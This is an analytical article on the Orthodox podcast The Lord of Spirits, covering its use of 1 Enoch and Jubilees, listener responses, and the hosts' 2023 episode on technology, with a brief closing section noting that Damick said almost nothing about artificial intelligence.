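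### 1 Enoch, Jubilees and the canon

The show is most distinctive for its use of Second Temple literature, the Jewish writings from the centuries before and around the time of Christ. In 2024 the hosts began a series on these books with the *Testaments of the Twelve Patriarchs*, calling it an exploration of religion in the time and place of the Apostles. They went on to Jubilees and, the following year, the *Apocalypse of Abraham*.

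They treat these books as evidence of what the first Christians took for granted. In the divine council episode, for example, De Young used Jubilees to explain why demons are still around. In his summary, the evil spirits beg God not to throw them all into the abyss, and he lets a tenth of them stay to afflict the wicked and drive them to repentance. De Young said that Jubilees is not in the Orthodox Bible, except for Ethiopians. But in the Gospels, demons beg Jesus not to send them into the abyss and ask whether he has come to torment them "before the time", which De Young took as a sign that the Gospel writers knew the idea.

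The link to the Gospels is plausible. The part about repentance is harder to find in Jubilees, where Mastema, the chief of the spirits, asks God to leave him some followers so that he can lead people astray. De Young seems to have read a later Christian explanation into the story.

1 Enoch is more contentious. It expands a few verses of Genesis 6, in which the "sons of God" have children by human women, into a long account of rebel angels and their giant offspring. The hosts have good reason to take it seriously, since the New Testament letter of Jude quotes it. But St. John Chrysostom, one of the weightiest authorities an Orthodox critic could cite, thought it absurd that angels without bodies could father children. He took the "sons of God" to be descendants of Adam's son Seth.

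The hosts have an answer to the physical difficulty. As Pageau recounted it to Damick, their explanation is that the angels united with women through pagan ritual, so they did not need bodies of their own. But the hosts still read "sons of God" differently from Chrysostom, and an Orthodox listener has to decide how much weight to give a Jewish book outside the canon against Chrysostom's reading.

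### What listeners have made of it

Pageau was delighted with this. He told Damick that he had spent years trying to get 1 Enoch back into discussion, that people were put off by "the angels and women parts", and that the show had given him better ways to talk about the book. Pageau was already friendly to the show and had interviewed both hosts on his own channel when it was two weeks old.

Boivin, a Catholic, wrote the fullest response from outside Orthodoxy, *The world reenchanted* (2021). He wrote that he came from "a dry materialistic background" and that the hosts had shown him how rich a Christian picture of the cosmos could be. He thought their work helped people overcome what the philosopher Charles Taylor calls the "buffered self", the modern sense of being sealed off from spiritual forces. Boivin credited De Young with most of the learning. He left the theology for further study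 and wanted Catholics to attempt something similar from their own tradition.

Boivin later told Damick that he had come across *Amon Sûl*, the podcast about Tolkien, before the one about demons.

Robert Wyllie's "Giant Slayer" (2022), in the Catholic magazine The Lamp, is weaker evidence. The magazine described it as an essay on King David, so anything in it about the podcast is probably incidental.

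Joseph Huneycutt's article in *The Word* the same year bears more directly on the show's influence. He named *The Lord of Spirits* among the media that some inquirers and catechumens, people preparing to join the Church, encounter before they enter parish life. *The Word* is the magazine of the archdiocese in which both hosts are priests, but the observation is believable. It doesn't establish that the show converted anyone, because people already curious about Orthodoxy look for Orthodox podcasts, and Huneycutt does not distinguish them from people whose curiosity began with the show.

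There has also been a rumour that the hosts recycle the work of a well-known biblical scholar. Damick and De Young (2026) joked about this in *Apostolic Apocalypse*, promising to reveal "the depth of the theft" without naming the scholar in the announcement. Others had certainly written about the divine council before them, including Michael Heiser, who brought it to a wide Evangelical readership in *The Unseen Realm* (2015). But one would expect overlap between people working on the same psalms, so it is not evidence of copying.

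Ordinary listeners complain more about the show's manner than its sources. One Apple Podcasts reviewer, about thirty episodes in, had "grown significantly" in understanding the faith but was tired of the digressions and what sounded like forced laughter. This reviewer thought the last ten or fifteen minutes were usually the best because the hosts finally got serious. Another Apple reviewer described a listener who asked a question and got about ten minutes of ranting in reply. The reviewer called it "lazy hostility" and was less interested in Orthodoxy because of it.

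## What he has said about technology and AI

Listeners had been asking about technology for some time before Damick and De Young devoted an episode of *The Lord of Spirits* to it. In *The Art and Science of Technomancy* (2023), they defined technology, went through ancient stories about its origins, and asked how Christians should live with it. De Young did most of the explaining, so the main argument is his. Damick agreed with nearly all of it and added points of his own, especially in his closing remarks about why he works on the internet.

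### Technology as know-how

De Young began with *techne*, the Greek word behind "technology", which he defined as knowledge of how to use things to bring about a result. In an earlier episode he had described it alongside four other ways of knowing. The *nous* is a spiritual sense that receives thoughts much as an eye receives sights. *Episteme* is knowledge that someone can demonstrate by a mathematical proof or a repeated experiment. Prudence is knowing what to do in a moral situation, and wisdom is recognising patterns in how the world works. A person can be strong in one and weak in another, so a monk who has seen Christ in glory might be bad at calculus.

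De Young used a rock to explain techne. A geologist can say what it is made of and how it got there. A skilled worker may know neither, but can see that it would fit into a wall or grind grain. As soon as someone puts the rock to use, De Young said, it is technology. By this definition carts, barns and clothes are technology too, and so are ideas and stories, which people make out of existing material for a purpose. He thought the Amish were arbitrary about which technology they accept, and Damick pointed out that they clearly use razors. De Young had joked at the start that technology is bad, but said nobody could consistently believe this of all technology.

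Damick observed that authors and philosophers, like engineers, invent things. He then repeated an etymology he had learned from De Young, that "invent" means to come in. This fit De Young's view that ideas reach people from outside, but the Latin verb *invenire* means to come upon or find something, so the person comes to the idea.

Damick uses the term "Luddite Line" for the point at which someone stops accepting new devices. He said you can tell that people have reached theirs when they start calling a device "this thing". He used to say he would never own a cell phone, then bought a flip phone for work in 2007, the year he began parish ministry. De Young said he would give up his own phone the day he retired as a priest. They agreed that people may draw such lines for themselves, but a line that moves when someone gets a new job is little evidence of whether a technology is good.

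### Tools and agents

De Young argued that because techne is knowledge of instruments, its products cannot act by themselves. If an iPhone seems to listen to its owner and suggest purchases, the real agent is whoever wrote the software and is harvesting the data.

De Young applied the same rule to ideas. He said that religion cannot start a war, although people can use it to justify one. Damick suggested that an atheist might at least say that religion motivates wars, but De Young rejected that too. His main example was the slave trade. He said planters wanted forced labour for sugar plantations, and scientists and theologians came up with racist theories afterwards to defend the practice.

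Damick summed this up as "conviction follows conditioning", meaning that beliefs grow out of actions. He added that beliefs then reinforce those actions, which makes the claim milder and easier to defend. By the end of the evening, De Young was saying that masters had used fear, racial animosity and pride to enslave both Israelis and Palestinians, which would be difficult if those ideas didn't affect people.

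### Magic and the Eucharist

De Young said that ancient people did not separate the material world from the spiritual one, so their know-how extended to the gods. Damick gave the example of the *Iliad*, which he was rereading. He said that the heroes roast meat or pour out wine before almost every fight to get a god on their side, and he called this "very tactical".

De Young thought that treating gods or people as instruments dehumanises them and eventually leads to a mechanical picture of the universe with no room for free will. He said that most philosophers now accept that picture, but in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, only about 11% of the philosophers who answered rejected free will.

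A caller named Joseph asked how magic differs from techne, and how the Eucharist differs from magic when the priest says the same words every week. Damick answered that magic is a subset of techne. A magician expects a guaranteed result if he follows the recipe correctly, whether or not a spirit is involved. He said the Eucharist is "explicitly a request, a prayer to God to do something", and God does not have to do it. He added that Christ himself gave the rite to the Church, so people did not invent it to control him. Damick thought Americans sometimes mistake complicated worship for spells because they are used to informal Protestant services.

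He also argued that the Eucharist isn't magic. If it were, he said, the technique would have to be essentially the same everywhere, but the Byzantine and Latin rites were quite different even before the Orthodox and Catholic churches split, and both were the Eucharist. This argument is weak, because bakers have many recipes for bread and ancient magicians had many love spells.

The argument from prayer is better, and De Young supported it. In the Liturgy of St. Basil, he said, the priest asks God not to withhold the grace of the Holy Spirit because of the priest's own sins. He also mentioned the pagan priests who examined an animal's entrails to learn whether the god had accepted the sacrifice.

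That comparison raises another difficulty, because pagan gods could also refuse. God's freedom to say no distinguishes the Eucharist from magic, but not from the sacrifices in the *Iliad*. To distinguish it from those, Damick needs his point that Christ gave the rite and invites people to take part in it. An unbeliever has no reason to accept this, but Joseph was asking how Orthodox Christians understand their own worship, and Damick answered him clearly.

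### The sages of Babylon and the family of Cain

De Young explained the origin of technology through the Babylonian story of the *apkallu*, seven supernatural sages who advised the kings before the flood. The first was Adapa, a kind of fish-person who came out of the rivers. The gods later imprisoned the sages in the abyss for giving humans knowledge of technology. According to De Young, Hammurabi's dynasty claimed to have kept some of the secret wisdom and used the story to justify its rule.

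De Young read Genesis 4 as a reply to stories of this kind. In the last generation of Cain's family, Jabal keeps livestock, Jubal is the father of those who play the lyre and pipe, and Tubal-cain forges bronze and iron. Their father, Lamech, boasts to his wives about killing a man. De Young took the livestock to mean that people were eating animals before God had allowed it, and he connected the music with pagan rites and the metal with weapons. The Jewish writers of 1 Enoch and Jubilees blamed demons for knowledge that the Babylonians were proud of. In these books, he said, fallen spirits teach sorcery, divination and the arts of seduction, including eye make-up.

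Damick had explained the livestock as hoarding, since hunter-gatherers all have equal access to food, and De Young told him he had missed part of the explanation. Neither explanation easily accounts for Abel, who keeps sheep earlier in the same chapter and whose offering from the flock God accepts. De Young also said that no technology comes from the line of Seth, but Noah, who belongs to that line, builds an ark to measurements that God gives him. The point about weapons has better support in 1 Enoch, where a rebel angel teaches people to make swords and shields, though Genesis does not mention them.

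Damick contributed Greek and Germanic parallels. He said that Prometheus's gift of fire was partly about sacrifice, because Prometheus taught people to burn bones wrapped in fat for Zeus and keep the steaks for themselves. In Hesiod's version, that trick is a separate, earlier event. Zeus withholds fire in revenge for it, and Prometheus then steals the fire. Damick said that in Germanic stories, dwarves and figures such as Wayland the Smith tend to supply "cool stuff", especially weapons, rather than the kind of knowledge that makes someone a king.

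### Knowledge that comes too early

De Young thought that some knowledge of this kind is forbidden when people are not ready for it, but that none is forbidden permanently. He did not conclude that such knowledge is evil. Damick compared this to bringing up children, saying that a four-year-old is perfectly capable of learning to strike a match but still should not be taught.

They found the same idea in the Garden of Eden. God and the angels have the knowledge of good and evil, so the tree that gives it cannot be evil. Adam and Eve were too immature for its fruit and would have received it one day. Damick remarked that the tree "wasn't just an ornamental tree". De Young said that Jews and early Christians had consistently understood the story this way, but the agreement was not as wide as he suggested. Some did, including Theophilus of Antioch, who wrote in the second century that Adam was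 still an infant. But St. Augustine thought the command not to eat the fruit was there to teach obedience.

De Young then argued that humanity has to mature as a whole. It would not have been enough for Tubal-cain to be wise, because, as Damick put it, technology always spreads. De Young compared this with the Church Fathers' reading of Israel's history as generations of testing and repentance that led to Mary, who was ready to become Christ's mother. He believes that the Holy Spirit is still guiding history towards something. Damick added that this is not deterministic, and that people usually see the direction only afterwards, as converts do when they look back on their own lives. *Is Progress Even a Thing?* (Damick and De Young, 2025) took up the wider question of what change is and whether it has a purpose.

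De Young also repeated a remark he believed was St. Sophrony's, that God would allow people more technology if they were holier. This is hard to reconcile with the atomic bomb, which De Young himself gave as an example of knowledge people got before they were ready for it.

### The collective test

De Young said that when he condemns social media, people usually answer by telling him about some good thing they do with it. He thinks this misses the point, and that they should ask what a technology is doing to communities and what people mainly use it for. Since he had already said that tools do nothing by themselves, he must mean the first question to be about what people are doing to one another with the technology. If the answers are bad, he thinks people should move away from it until they have developed, together, the wisdom to use it well.

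De Young applied the test to metalworking. He accepted that some people did good things with it in Tubal-cain's time, but said that on the whole they used it for killing, so humanity was not ready. He has no objection to blacksmiths now, so the verdict can change, but he did not say how long a society should wait before reaching one. The earliest metal objects archaeologists have found are mostly small things such as beads, pins and awls, which contradicts his claim that weapons are the first thing people make when they learn to work metal.

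De Young's other case was the internet. He said a boy could use a computer in his room to listen to *The Lord of Spirits*, but his parents should not put one there, because most of what reached him would be something else. He claimed that at least half of the internet is pornography, citing only "a certain rule", which was probably a joke. *A Billion Wicked Thoughts* (2011), by Ogi Ogas and Sai Gaddam, puts the share at about 4% of the million most popular websites. His advice to parents holds even at 4%, but a test based on a technology's *main* use depends on the actual figure.

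De Young complained more broadly that the internet isolates people. He said that radio, early television and air travel had connected them and given them a common culture to argue about, but that now they have their own news and their own facts. Damick thought the decline had happened in two stages. First, people stopped paying attention to the places where they lived, where they could go to a town council meeting and be heard, and followed national affairs instead. Then the flood of information became too much, and they retreated into echo chambers.

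Neither of them cited research for this. In a 2022 literature review for the Reuters Institute, Amy Ross Arguedas and colleagues found that echo chambers are much less widespread than people commonly assume. Damick's second stage may describe some people well, but probably not most.

### Isolation and compromise

In his closing remarks, Damick also treated isolation as a spiritual problem. He said human beings are "permeable", meaning open to spiritual influence whether they like it or not. Boivin had praised the show for helping people overcome the "buffered self", but Damick warned that nobody is sealed off to begin with. He said people who use technology to withdraw from others, especially other Christians, only leave themselves open to "other spirits".

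He therefore thought it dangerous to keep trying to build a perfectly customised life, which he called a constant temptation for Americans. His example was the growing number of KitKat varieties. He had nothing against the mint ones but wanted people to think about how always looking for more choice affects them. He also mentioned hearing that day that sad people who isolate themselves can slide into depression, which is a sensible warning even for someone who doesn't believe in spirits.

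After De Young noted the irony of making these arguments on an internet show, Damick discussed it at more length. He pointed out that he was in Pennsylvania and De Young in Louisiana, and that people were listening that night in London and Uruguay. He had also met a monk on Mount Athos, the monastic peninsula in Greece, who listened to Ancient Faith Radio. Damick said he would not be doing his job if he did not believe the internet could be used for good.

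But he did not think this justified everything about such media. He said that whatever he does will be at least partly bad, so he has to ask how he can do the most good, "knowing full well that I am compromised", and repent as much as possible. He compared his work to that of missionaries in a marketplace, which has always been full of temptations. He said this work requires "an asceticism of attention", a discipline over what one looks at and listens to. He also said that all his public work is meant to send people back to "3D parish life", and that anyone really dedicated to that life does not need his books or podcasts.

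Damick's defence that listeners benefit is hard to reconcile with De Young's test, because De Young had just said that individual good uses cannot settle the matter. They may have been answering different questions, with De Young asking whether a community should accept a technology and Damick asking what a priest should do when everyone is already using it. On that reading, a priest could use a technology to reach people without thinking that the community was right to accept it.

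That only works up to a point, because De Young concluded that people should move away from a harmful technology, and a good programme gives them a reason to stay. Damick agreed that humanity does "a lot of bad things with technology", but he recommended restraint and repentance, and did not tell anyone to leave the internet. His position is consistent if the collective test is a warning, but if it is a rule, he is breaking it, and he comes close to acknowledging this when he admits that he is compromised. De Young, who called himself a "tech-pessimist", broadcasts on the same show and has the same problem.

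They gave the same answer, the parish. De Young ended by saying that it is now the only place where people can refuse something together, such as buying so many things they do not need. A congregation could apply his test to itself in a way that a scattered audience cannot.

Damick's own habits show how difficult the restraint is. When someone jokingly asked him earlier that day how to cope with withdrawal after three weeks without an episode, he replied, "Go take a walk!" Yet as he signed off, he told listeners that they shouldn't be on Facebook, but that if they were, they could follow the show's page and join its discussion group.

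### Artificial intelligence

Damick mentioned AI only in his introduction, and neither host came back to it. He said that people were perhaps more addicted to technology, and more afraid of it, than at any time in recent memory. He then asked, "Will AI take over?", along with questions about robot police, the Matrix and the Borg from *Star Trek*, and told listeners they would have to find some other podcast for the answers. A search found no direct statements by Damick on AI from 2024 to 2026, though he may have discussed it in a blog post or in one of the many episodes without a transcript.

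His own network had already released another podcast on the subject. Three months earlier, Soroka (2023), in *AI*, had interviewed Brett Parshall, the head of the company Techneosis, about the ethics and theology of artificial intelligence. A July 2023 episode of *The Life of the Church Today* had also dealt with Orthodoxy and AI. More recently, Haldas (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Have a Silicon Soul?*, discussed how AI might endanger people's growth as human beings. Damick oversees the ministry's content but hosted none of these programmes, and the views of its podcasters are not necessarily his own.

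Ancient Faith Ministries' *Content Contributors Policy* (2022), which Damick enforces, does not mention AI, so it does not show his opinion of it either. The text was revised in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT came out. The policy requires contributors to keep within Orthodox teaching on their personal websites and social media as well as on the ministry's platforms. They may post political opinions on their own accounts, but the ministry does not want its platforms caught up in the 24-hour news cycle. This fits with Damick's complaint about people who follow national politics and ignore their own towns.

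Other Orthodox writers spoke much more freely about AI in those years. In *Contemporary Orthodox Views of Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence in Online Resources*, Nicolaidis and Costache (2025) surveyed material from before 2024, ranging from careful analysis to an anonymous article that likened AI to the Beast of the Apocalypse. They complained that the alarmist writers at best confuse technology with its misuse.

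Damick and De Young mostly avoid that mistake when they discuss technology in general, because they distinguish knowledge from what people do with it. De Young told listeners not to conclude that demons had supplied every technological leap. Damick agreed, saying inventions often come from people tinkering and building on one another's work.
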